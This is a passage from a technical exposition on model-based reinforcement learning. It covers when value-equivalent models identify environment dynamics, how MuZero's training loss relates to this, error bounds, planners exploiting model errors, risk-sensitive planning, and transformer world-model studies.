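With the rewards 10, 0 and 5 from the parcel example, Δ is (0, −5, −5, 10). If p₁ is 0.1, the other true probabilities are 0.3 each, and adding 0.02 × Δ gives a second model:

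| | Door | Customer | Depot | Neighbour | p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

This is the same freedom as in the original parcel example, but here it remains under every policy and discount factor. A different policy changes how often the agent takes the action, but not where the action leads. A different discount factor multiplies the values of all three absorbing states by the same number, so their ratios stay the same.

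If the three rewards are equal, Δ is zero, but then any shift of probability among the three states leaves the Q-value unchanged, so two numbers are free instead of one. With only two absorbing states, any shift of probability between them would change the Q-value unless their rewards were equal. The construction therefore needs three absorbing states and a starting state.

Letcher and colleagues conclude that extra policies and discount factors are not usually enough to identify the dynamics. Their proof shows only that these additions fail in some environments, not that such environments are typical. If every state offers a choice that matters, correct values for all policies do identify the dynamics. But an agent can't rely on this without knowing a lot about its environment, and many real tasks have outcomes after which the agent's actions no longer affect its reward.

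Adding policies or lengthening the horizon for the same reward therefore can't generally replace adding new rewards. A second reward, given only when the neighbour has the parcel, would distinguish the two models in the table. Letcher and colleagues prove that enough suitably different rewards identify the dynamics of any finite environment, including this one.

### The link to MuZero

To train a model for proper value equivalence, we could penalise the difference between vπ and the result of applying k model updates to it. The agent doesn't know vπ during training, but Grimm and colleagues show that an estimate v can take its place:

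‖vπ − T̃πᵏ vπ‖ ≤ (γᵏ + γⁿ) ‖vπ − v‖ + ‖Tπⁿ v − T̃πᵏ v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any state. The last term compares n updates in the environment with k updates in the model, and the agent can estimate it from recorded transitions. The other term is the error of the estimate itself, and it counts for less as k and n grow. With γ = 0.9 and k = n = 20, the factor in front of it is about 0.24.

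MuZero's training similarly runs the model for several steps along a recorded sequence of actions and penalises errors in the predicted rewards and values. Grimm and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this loss. Under a mild smoothness assumption, they prove that the square of the proper value equivalence error for the policy that collected the data is at most a constant times the expected loss. A model with zero expected loss would therefore be properly value-equivalent for that policy. They used this connection to modify MuZero, which brought a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

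When outcomes are random, the loss can't reach zero, and the bound then barely constrains the model that minimises the loss. Voelcker and colleagues show that MuZero's loss favours models with too little variance. It can also teach the agent wrong values even if its model is perfect, because the outcome it samples from the model may differ from the one that really occurred. In the original parcel example, the model might sample a delivery, worth 10, when the neighbour really took the parcel, worth 5. If the three outcomes arise only from this attempt, the loss is smallest when the agent values each of them at their average, 6. The agent then still values the attempt correctly, but it can no longer tell a good outcome from a bad one.

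The bound also covers only the policy that collected the data, while the guarantee of optimal planning needs every deterministic policy. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's models evaluate different policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in deterministic versions, and compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies would really earn. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and the errors grew as a policy differed more from the one that had collected the data. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions that its learned policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those. But He and colleagues found that the errors still limit how far planning with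 the model can improve on what the agent already does.

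## How wrong an admissible model can be on other tasks

An admissible model gives correct answers for the policies and functions the agent needed when it learned the model. It can give wrong answers on a different task, and how wrong they are depends mostly on how closely the new task resembles the old ones.

### The worst error on a new function

Take a single state and action, assume the model has the right rewards, and let u be a function that was not in V. The worst error on u is the largest gap between its true expected value and its expected value under any admissible model:

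E(u) = max | Σ p̃(s′) u(s′) − Σ p(s′) u(s′) |, over all admissible p̃.

By the span result, the worst error E(u) is zero if u is a weighted sum of functions in V and a constant. For any other u, it is positive as long as all the true probabilities are positive, because they can then shift slightly without changing the expected value of any function in V.

In the parcel example, requiring the correct expected value of v = (10, 0, 5) left the models (0.6 − t/2, 0.4 − t/2, t), with t between 0 and 0.8. Suppose a new task gives the robot a reward of 10 if the neighbour ends up with the parcel and 0 otherwise. The true expected reward is 2, but the models give anything from 0 to 8, so the worst error is 6. If the robot could earn 4 by doing something else, a model with t = 0.8 would lead it to attempt the delivery and earn 2 less on average.

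We can find the upper limit of 8 without checking each model. The function 20 − 2v has the values (0, 20, 10), so it is never below the new reward. Every admissible model gives this function an expected value of 20 − 2 × 6 = 8, so none can give the new reward an expected value above 8. By linear programming theory, the best bound of this kind is always exact. An agent that knows only the expected values of the functions in V can therefore work out how uncertain it is about a new task.

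The worst error is smaller when the new task resembles the old one. If the rewards for the three outcomes are 9, 0 and 6, the true expected reward is 5.7 and the models give between 5.4 and 6.6, so the worst error is 0.9. In general, if some weighted sum of the functions in V and a constant stays within η of u in every state, E(u) is at most 2η. This is because the model gets the expected value of the weighted sum right, and the remainder lies between −η and η, so its expected value can be wrong by at most 2η. In this example, 0.9v + 0.75 stays within 0.75 of the new rewards, so the bound is 1.5.

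### From one step to many

Errors in single steps can add up when the agent plans far ahead. Suppose the model's expected value of vπ is wrong by at most e for every state and action, and let D be the largest difference between ṽπ and vπ in any state. The model's value for a state inherits the one-step error and whatever error there is in its values for the next states, both discounted once. So

D ≤ γe + γD, which gives D ≤ γe / (1 − γ).

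With γ = 0.9 the bound is 9e, and with γ = 0.99 it is 99e.

The one-step error can also grow with the horizon, because values grow with it. If rewards lie between 0 and R, values can be as high as R/(1 − γ). If a model puts a fraction x of the probability on the wrong next states, its one-step error can be up to xR/(1 − γ), and the bound on D becomes γxR/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and x = 0.01, the bound is 99, nearly as large as the maximum possible value of 100.

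Errors this large can occur. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, so its value is 100. If the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step that it breaks for good, the machine's value in the model is only about 50.

The guarantee for proper value equivalence weakens accordingly. If the model values every deterministic policy to within D, and σ is optimal in the model, then for any deterministic policy π

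vσ ≥ ṽσ − D ≥ ṽπ − D ≥ vπ − 2D.

The planner can lose up to 2D, once because it overrates its own choice and once because it underrates the best one.

These are worst cases. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an error about a state the agent never reaches does no harm. But errors can build up in practice. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a planet's next position, then fed its predictions back in to generate 50 more. The initial error was small, but it grew so fast that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the inputs during training made the predictions much more stable, because the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs.

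### Distances as sets of test functions

We can measure the distance between the model and the truth as the model's largest error in the expected value of any function in a chosen set of test functions.

If the only test function is v, the distance is the error in the expected value of v, which is zero for every admissible model in the parcel example. If the test functions are all functions with values between 0 and 1, the distance is the total variation distance, which equals half the sum of the absolute errors in the individual transition probabilities. The worst test function is then 1 wherever the model's probability is too high and 0 elsewhere.

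The Wasserstein distance lies between these extremes. Given a distance between states, its test functions are all those with slope at most 1, meaning that their values in any two states differ by no more than the distance between them. It equals the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where moving probability x over distance d takes x × d work. Farahmand and colleagues' 2017 loss, which takes the worst value function in a set of candidates, is a distance of the same general kind. Asadi and colleagues showed in 2018 that it becomes the Wasserstein distance if the candidates are all the functions of bounded slope.

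Suppose the neighbour lives 0.1 km from the customer, and the depot is 5 km from both. The table compares three models with the true probabilities, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Model (delivered, depot, neighbour) | Error in expected v | Wasserstein distance (km) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 1.53 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

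The last model confuses the customer with the neighbour but is right about the depot. It is easily the best of the three by Wasserstein distance, because the two doors are close together. But it is the only one that gets v wrong, because v drops from 10 to 5 between those doors, a slope of 50 per km. The error of 1.5 is this slope times the Wasserstein distance of 0.03 km, which is the largest error possible for a function whose slope is at most 50 per km.

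Adding test functions can only increase the distance between a model and the truth. This also explains why the admissible set shrinks as V grows, since fewer models remain at distance zero. Under the Wasserstein and total variation distances, only the true model has distance zero.

### Why planners find a model's errors

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, so the errors a planner runs into aren't random.

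Suppose the robot with the new task can choose between ten addresses. The true expected reward is 3 at one of them and 2 at the other nine. The model gives 2.5 for the best address, and its estimates for the others are spread evenly between 0 and 4. These estimates are about right on average, but the planner picks the address with an estimate of 4 and earns 2. With more addresses, the planner would be more likely to find one that the model badly overrates. The number of possible plans grows rapidly with their length, so searching over long plans gives the planner many chances to pick an overrated one. Long plans can also reach situations that were rare in the training data, where the model is least reliable. He et al. found that searching MuZero's model without guidance from its learned policy failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

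If a model values every policy correctly, there is nothing to exploit. The danger comes from new rewards and from policies the model never had to value correctly.

In the position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with an "exploitability gap". An optimiser finds the best policy it can inside the model. The gap is the return the model predicts for this policy minus the policy's actual return in the real environment, which is 4 − 2 = 2 in the example above. To look for larger gaps, they suggest searching for the action sequences with the highest predicted value and carrying out those that are safe. Running many trials on real robots is expensive, so in that setting they ask for at least a check that the model's top-rated plans succeed.

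Such checks seem to be rare. Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly forty recent works that use world models to evaluate or improve policies or to generate training data, and found essentially none that reported this gap. Only about a dozen tested whether the model ranks a fixed set of policies correctly. These counts rely on the metrics in their survey tables, so they may have missed results in appendices.

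The exploitability gap detects only overestimates. In the ten-stage lock, the model wrongly predicted that the correct first button ends the attempt. A planner using this model predicts that it will earn nothing and almost certainly does earn nothing, so the gap is zero even though the planner misses the only reward. Yu and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the policy falls short of the best known policy, if there is one. For the lock, with γ = 0.9, that shortfall would be 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

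### When the agent cares about risk

A new task can keep the old rewards and change only the agent's attitude to risk. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows that proper value equivalence is then no longer enough to plan optimally, even if it holds for every policy.

Their example has one state and two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and always choosing b gives a discounted return that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. This happens, for instance, when b gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability at each step and γ is 0.5. In the model, both actions always give a reward of 0. Every policy has an expected return of 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model is properly value-equivalent for all policies. An agent that dislikes variance should always choose a, but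 it can't distinguish a from b using the model.

A common way to express such caution is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. With τ = 0.5, always choosing b has a conditional value at risk of −1 in the environment and 0 in the model.

Kastner and colleagues prove that this problem affects every measure of risk that depends on more than the expected return. If a measure ranks one distribution above another with the same mean, we can make them the rewards of two actions. A model that replaces each reward with its mean is still properly value-equivalent, but it makes the actions look identical.

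They also show how large the loss can be for measures that ignore the best share α of outcomes and average the rest with weights that never favour better outcomes over worse ones. For each such measure, there is an environment and a properly value-equivalent model for which planning in the model loses at least αR/(1 − γ) from every state, where R is the limit on the size of rewards. For example, in a one-step case, a lottery pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option pays 9. An agent that ignores the best 10% of outcomes should value the lottery at 0 and take the safe option. If its model predicts that the lottery always pays its mean of 10, the agent chooses the lottery, which is worth 9 less by the agent's measure.

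A model that gives the correct distribution of returns for every policy is good enough for planning with any risk measure. Distributions are hard to learn in full, so Kastner and colleagues suggest matching a few chosen statistics instead. If the model gets these right for every policy, the agent can plan optimally for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. For example, a model with the correct mean and variance lets the agent plan optimally for the mean minus a penalty on the variance. The span result has the same form, with functions of the next state in place of statistics of the return.

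In experiments on three small environments, policies from models trained to match the first two moments of the return had a better conditional value at risk at τ = 0.5 than policies from properly value-equivalent models. On an option-trading task, adding a moment-matching model improved an existing risk-sensitive algorithm at all τ below about 0.8. A properly value-equivalent model did not give the same benefit at low τ, where the agent is most cautious. Conditional value at risk isn't a weighted sum of the first two moments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these gains. The gains suggest that matching a second statistic can help even when the matched statistics don't fully determine the measure of risk.

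### Good directions from an incoherent map

Two studies of transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, found similar failures on a much larger scale. These networks predict sequences and don't use rewards or Bellman updates, so the theory applies to them only by analogy. They had to master predicting the next item, and the researchers tested them on other tasks.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest paths, another from 31 million shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and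 a third from 91 million random walks.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new pairs of start and destination were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

To test whether the networks had learned a consistent map, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same final destination. A network with the right map should allow the same continuations after both routes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this result, because correct routes with errors added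 at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has the right map if it always identifies exactly which next turns are legal. But near-perfect accuracy can require very little knowledge. In their example game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always treats all seven columns as legal is right in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

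The faulty maps mattered once there were detours. The researchers replaced some turns with random legal ones, and each network had to continue the route from there. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns and to 8% when they replaced 10%. For the random-walk network, 74% of routes were still valid when they replaced three quarters of turns.

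The random walks included many turns that no efficient route would take, so the network trained on them had to handle more situations. It also had far more training data than the shortest-path network and about 17 times as many parameters. But the network trained on the altered maps was as large as the random-walk network, had ten times as many sequences as the shortest-path network, and still had the worst map score of all. Variety therefore probably mattered more than size, though the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

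Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that longer training helps. Performance was still improving after the single pass through the data that Vafa and colleagues had used. After six passes over the random walks, an ordinary transformer gave the same continuations after equivalent routes in 65% of cases, and 85% of its routes were valid with detours at three quarters of turns. Teoh and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state, which raised these figures to 71% and 95%. The map reconstructed from this second transformer had only scattered, mostly local errors.

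Training a network to predict several turns at once has had mixed results. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a network trained this way treated equivalent routes more alike but was slightly worse at telling different situations apart. Teoh and colleagues found no improvement on equivalent routes, although the network handled detours better.

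### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly.

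They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. Three didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

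This comparison is not entirely fair, because a light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. A network can therefore predict orbits without inferring the mass, even though the force is proportional to it. But this explains at most part of the error. When Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in our solar system so that the planet's mass made no difference, the network's force predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the formula was wrong again.

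Their tests on the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn roughly what their original task requires, much as a value-equivalent model keeps only what affects values. They took a network that predicted legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one.

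Liu and colleagues replied that the network's design partly caused the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were close together. The network therefore learned only a rough map of space, without the accurate distances it needed to compute forces. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could see. A network that saw two learned something like Newton's account of the motion, and the force could be read almost perfectly from its internal activity (R² of about 0.999). A network that saw 100 learned something like Kepler's account. The force could be read less accurately (R² of about 0.9), but the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit could be read almost perfectly.

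Their test was easier in that every orbit in their data had the same central mass. They also checked only whether the network contained information about the force, not whether it would use that information on a new task. Even so, the result shows that the same prediction task can lead to different internal models. The networks with longer memories also made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer who cared only about predicting orbits would choose one of these, even though it represents the force less accurately.

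## How many rewards it takes to fix the dynamics

An admissible model can fail on a new reward because the old requirements didn't cover that reward. If the agent already has correct Q-values for the new reward, a model has to fit those too, and with enough rewards only the true dynamics fit. Letcher and colleagues work out how many rewards are enough.

### Several rewards as one system of equations

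Suppose an agent has Q-values for several rewards. Reward g pays r_g(s′) on arrival in state s′, and the agent may follow a different policy for each reward. Arriving in s′ is then worth

M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γ v_g(s′),

the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of carrying on from there. For each state s and action a, the Bellman equation becomes

Σ p(s′ | s, a) M_g(s′) = Q_g(s, a), summing over next states s′.

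Each reward supplies one such equation. We can put the numbers M_g(s′) in a matrix M with one row per reward and one column per state, and write all the equations at once as

M P = Q,

where P lists the next-state probabilities for s and a, and Q lists the Q-values. We don't need the dynamics to compute M, because v_g(s′) is just the average of the agent's Q-values in s′, weighted by its policy. The probabilities are the only unknowns, and the equations are linear in them.

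If P and P̃ both fit, then M(P̃ − P) = 0, so the remaining models differ from the truth by a vector that M sends to zero. Each new row of M adds a linear condition on these vectors, which lowers the dimension of the space they form by one unless the row is a weighted sum of the existing rows. With |S| independent rows, M sends only the zero vector to zero, so the true dynamics are the only solution.

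In the parcel example, suppose the task ends with the attempt, so each outcome's value is just its reward. The rewards (10, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 10) then give the same equations as the two functions that identified the probabilities earlier. M sends only multiples of (0, 1, 0) to zero. The entries of the difference between two different sets of probabilities sum to zero, so that difference can't be such a multiple, and the two rewards fix the probabilities. With a third independent reward, the equations would fix them without the rule that probabilities sum to 1.

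### As many rewards as states

Letcher and colleagues' main theorem, which doesn't use that rule, guarantees that Q-values for almost every choice of |S| rewards identify the dynamics of any finite environment, whatever the policies. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all rewards, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1. The theorem also holds if the agent follows the optimal policy for each reward. A designer who already has |S| rewards in mind can ensure this result by adding a little random noise to each.

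In practice, designers often use one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise. These rewards are independent of each other, but the rows of M also have to be independent. They always are if the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal. M then contains the same numbers as the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Its entry Ψ(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, counting the present moment as a visit. As Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, set out, this matrix satisfies

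Ψ = I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + … = (I − γPπ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and Pπ contains the chance of moving from each state to each other state under π. Multiplying Ψ by a list of rewards for being in each state gives the value function for those rewards.

We can also run the formula backwards, which gives

Pπ = (I − Ψ⁻¹)/γ.

For the billboard that changes colour with probability 0.2, with γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits starting from red is about 6.09 for red and 3.91 for blue, and the reverse holds from blue. The matrix of these four values has an inverse with 0.28 on the diagonal and −0.18 off it. The chance of staying red is therefore (1 − 0.28)/0.9 = 0.8, and the chance of changing is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) gives an equivalent formula and extends it to continuous state spaces.

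The successor representation of states reveals only the policy's transitions between states, averaged over the actions it takes. A larger matrix counts visits to state-action pairs instead, and *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that this matrix is always invertible too. Inverting it gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and that the policy then chooses a′. Summing over a′ gives p(s′ | s, a), even for actions the policy never takes.

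If the agent changes its policy with the goal, each row of M depends on a different policy, and independent rewards can produce dependent rows. Letcher and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent can move from any state to any other. For two of the goals, the policy has a state in which the agent stays forever without reaching the goal. When γ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, the matrix is

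| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 3.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Goal 2 | 2.41 | 3.41 | 0 |
| Goal 3 | 2.41 | 0 | 3.41 |

and it sends (1, −0.71, −0.71) to zero. The entries of this vector sum to −0.41, so the rule that probabilities sum to 1 would still identify the dynamics here.

Such failures are rare. Letcher and colleagues prove that with |S| independent rewards, only finitely many discount factors can cause one for given policies, and almost no policies (a set of zero volume) can cause one for a given discount factor. The first result covers an agent that always takes the best action, but the second may not, because deterministic policies also form a set of zero volume.

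### Fewer rewards when few outcomes are possible

A robot that moves one square at a time can't reach most of its environment in a single step. If each action has at most N possible outcomes and we know which states they are, N − 1 rewards identify the dynamics, again for almost every choice of rewards. Solving for N unknown probabilities takes N equations, and one of these is that the probabilities sum to 1. For the parcel, N is 3, so two rewards are enough, however many other states the environment has. In an environment where any state can follow any other, N is |S|, so using the equation for the sum lowers the main theorem's requirement from |S| rewards to |S| − 1.

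If we know only that each action has at most N outcomes, but not which ones, 2N − 1 rewards are enough. Two candidate models might have no outcomes in common, so their difference can involve up to 2N states. Ruling out every such difference takes 2N equations, one of which is the sum rule. When 2N is larger than |S|, |S| − 1 rewards are still enough.

If we know that the environment is deterministic, then N = 1 and the formula gives a single reward. The Bellman equation reduces to M_g(s′) = Q_g(s, a), so we can find where an action leads by looking for the state whose worth equals the Q-value. This works whenever no two states have the same worth, which is true for almost every reward.

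The standard reward for reaching a goal in a maze is one of the exceptions, because cells at equal distance from the goal have equal value. Adding random noise to the reward gives these cells different values. So does a reward that falls off as a bell curve with distance on the map, for almost every choice of centre. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already proposed recovering a model from a value function by rearranging the Bellman equation. According to Letcher and colleagues, that method works only in deterministic environments and needs states that are far apart to have clearly different values, a condition that rarely holds.

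One reward can be enough here, even though Letcher and colleagues also prove that one reward can leave the dynamics undetermined under every policy and discount factor. Their impossibility proof uses an action with random outcomes. Suppose delivering a parcel is worth 10, returning it to the depot 0 and leaving it with a neighbour 5, and an action has a Q-value of 5. If we know that the action can have only one outcome, the parcel must go to the neighbour. Otherwise, an even chance of delivery or a return to the depot fits equally well. So the environment must be deterministic, and whoever extracts the model must know that it is.

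### Optimal values and optimal actions

An earlier theorem, in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses only the best achievable value of each state under each reward, not the value of each action. In a deterministic environment, knowing these values for |S| rewards, each for being in a different state, is enough to recover the dynamics up to relabelling the actions. We learn which states the agent can move to from each state, but the names of the actions are arbitrary.

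Turner's proof uses the values to work out distances between states. If the only reward is for being in state s, a state d steps away is worth γᵈ times as much as s. Apart from s, the states with the highest value are therefore one step away. Repeating this for every s gives the whole map. Dividing the value of a state one step away by the value of s gives γ, so Turner doesn't need to assume it is known.

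This fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot can drive straight to the depot or straight to the neighbour, and also has a third action that takes it to one or the other at random. Whatever the rewards, one of the first two actions is always at least as good as the third, so the third never affects an optimal value. Its probabilities therefore can't be inferred even from the optimal values for all possible rewards. Letcher and colleagues avoid this problem by using Q-values, which also cover actions that a good agent would never choose.

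*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) assumes that we know only which actions are optimal. Knowing the optimal actions for every reward that depends on only the state and action does not identify the dynamics, but it usually does if rewards can also depend on the next state.

### When the Q-values are slightly wrong

Real agents have approximate Q-values. For each state and action, add up the absolute errors in the Q-values over all the rewards, and let e be the largest such total.

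In an environment that we know to be deterministic, small errors do no harm at all. Define the gap as the smallest difference in worth between two states, summed over the rewards. Matching each Q-value to the nearest state recovers the dynamics exactly if

e < gap / (2(1 + γ|A|)),

where |A| is the number of actions. (The theorem as printed multiplies by 1 + γ|A| instead of dividing by it, but the proof supports only this version.) Errors count twice because they affect both the Q-value we want to match and the worth of the states, which we compute from other Q-values. With a single reward, or one policy for all rewards, the factor |A| disappears.

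For instance, if states are worth 10, 5 and 0, the gap is 5. With one reward and γ = 0.9, any e below about 1.3 is harmless. No method can guarantee the right answer once e reaches half the gap, here 2.5, because true values of 10 and 5 could then both appear as 7.5.

When outcomes are random, errors in the Q-values carry over to the probabilities. If M has |S| independent rows, the absolute errors in the probabilities for any state and action add up to at most

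‖M⁺‖ (1 + γ|A|) e.

Here M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, is the matrix used to solve the equations for P. Its norm ‖M⁺‖ measures how much solving them can magnify an error. No method can guarantee a total error below (1 + γ)e/2.

The norm is large when the rewards are nearly redundant. Suppose the robot's second reward is (10, 0, 6) instead of (0, 0, 10). The true Q-values for the two rewards are then 6 and 6.2, and their difference, 0.2, is the probability that the neighbour gets the parcel. Overestimating the second Q-value by 0.1 raises the inferred probability to 0.3. With (0, 0, 10), the same error would raise it only to 0.21. Counting rewards is therefore not enough when values are inexact, because a reward that barely differs from the others adds little usable information.

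Letcher and colleagues get a simpler bound for one goal per state and a single policy. If e is below ½, the total error in the probabilities is at most 4e/(1 − 2e), which is about 0.22 for e = 0.05. Keeping the Q-value errors to a total of 0.05 is demanding. The Q-values for all the goals add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99, so 0.05 is one part in 2,000 of that sum.

### Continuous environments

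If the state consists of d continuous numbers, such as positions and speeds, M has infinitely many columns. Letcher and colleagues consider two kinds of reward. An indicator reward is 1 if the agent is within a distance σ of the goal and 0 otherwise. A Gaussian reward follows a bell curve centred on the goal.

| Outcomes | Reward | Goals that are enough | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Indicator | Every point within σ of a possible state | Episode ends at the goal |
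| Deterministic | Gaussian | A finite but very large set | Bounded state space, narrow bell curve, episode ends near the goal |
| Deterministic | Gaussian | Almost any 2d + 1 goals | Same policy for all goals, very smooth value functions |
| Random | Indicator | Every point within σ of a possible state | Same policy for all goals |
| Random | Gaussian | All points in some region, however small | Same policy for all goals |

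In most of these cases, where the goals are matters more than how many there are. With a thousand indicator goals in one corner of a room, the model can still confuse places in the opposite corner, at least if the robot never reaches a goal from there. A Gaussian reward is never zero, so it provides some information about every state. Because the bell curve is smooth, the expected rewards for all centres in a small region determine those for every other centre, and these determine the full distribution of next states.

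This last step is exact only in principle, because far from the goals the rewards are so small that tiny errors in the Q-values would obscure the information. Letcher and colleagues' error bounds cover only finite environments, so they don't establish how accurate the Q-values would have to be. The usual case in practice, with random outcomes and a different policy for each goal, is still open.

### P-learning

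Letcher and colleagues extract a model from an agent using a method they call P-learning. In Q-learning, the agent adjusts its Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for transitions in the environment. P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the model until the equation holds. It requires the agent's Q-values, its policies and the reward functions, but no data from the environment.

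At each step, the method picks a state, an action and a reward, and draws two next states from the current model. For each draw, it adds the reward on arrival to the discounted Q-value of the agent's next action, then subtracts the Q-value of the original state and action. It uses the two differences to change the model's probabilities in the direction that reduces the squared error. A single draw would bias the estimate of that direction, and a second is easy to get because it comes from the model.

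In a small environment we can write the probabilities in a table and use the whole matrix at once:

P_new = P_old − α Mᵀ(M P_old − Q),

where α is the step size and Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps and exact Q-values, the table converges to the solution closest to the initial guess. Anything that M leaves undetermined stays as it was at the start.

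For the parcel with the single reward (10, 0, 5), suppose we start with a probability of ⅓ for each outcome. The basic method ends at about (0.413, 0.333, 0.373), which gives the correct expected value of 6 but adds up to 1.12. A version that restores valid probabilities after every step ends at (0.433, 0.233, 0.333). The neighbour's probability is still the initial ⅓, although the true value is 0.2.

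A unique solution can also be wrong. With |S| rewards, almost any table of Q-values has exactly one solution, even one from an agent at the start of its training. The solution may contain negative numbers and need not resemble the environment. The accuracy of the extracted model shows whether the agent's values contain knowledge of the dynamics.

### Tests in Four Rooms

Letcher and colleagues tested the finite theorems on three versions of Four Rooms, the 68-state navigation task. They used a form of Q-learning to train ten agents for each number of goals, and extracted a model from each agent's Q-values. To check whether the models were useful, they planned with them for two new tasks, which required reaching a target while avoiding certain cells, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment.

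| Version | Goals that were enough | Return on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the deterministic version, the researchers added random noise to the reward for reaching the goal, and the extracted model had no errors.

In the windy version, the agent moves in the chosen direction half the time and is otherwise blown 90 degrees to one side or the other. The researchers gave the extraction method the five possible next cells, which are the agent's current cell and its four neighbours. With five known candidates, the theory requires 5 − 1 = 4 rewards. One goal was not enough, but three already brought the return to within a few percent of optimal.

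In the teleporting version, four cells send the agent to a random one of the 16 cells in the opposite room. All other moves are deterministic. The main theorem requires 68 rewards here, but 20 gave a highly accurate model. Fewer than 68 can be enough because no action has more than 16 outcomes, so 2 × 16 − 1 = 31 rewards would be enough for almost every choice of rewards, even without knowing where the teleporters lead. The extraction method also ruled out negative probabilities, which removes many wrong models when most of the true probabilities are zero.

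The new tasks also only weakly tested whether the model had learned where the teleporters lead. In one, entering any teleporter ended the episode with no reward, so a model could be wrong about every destination and still produce the best policy. The near-optimal returns are therefore weaker evidence of an accurate model than the direct comparison with the true probabilities. Letcher and colleagues also extracted accurate models from agents with only four goals in two continuous control tasks, Reacher and MountainCar, although their theorems don't guarantee this for so few goals in these tasks.

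## What each added task costs in data and memory

Letcher and colleagues count how many exact Q-values determine the dynamics. An agent that learns from limited data is only approximately right, so a realistic requirement has to allow some error. The question is then how much the agent must learn and store to stay within that limit.

### From exact to approximate demands

*Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) accepts a model if k Bellman updates with it give a result within ε of the true one in every state, for every policy in Π and every function in V. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact classes.

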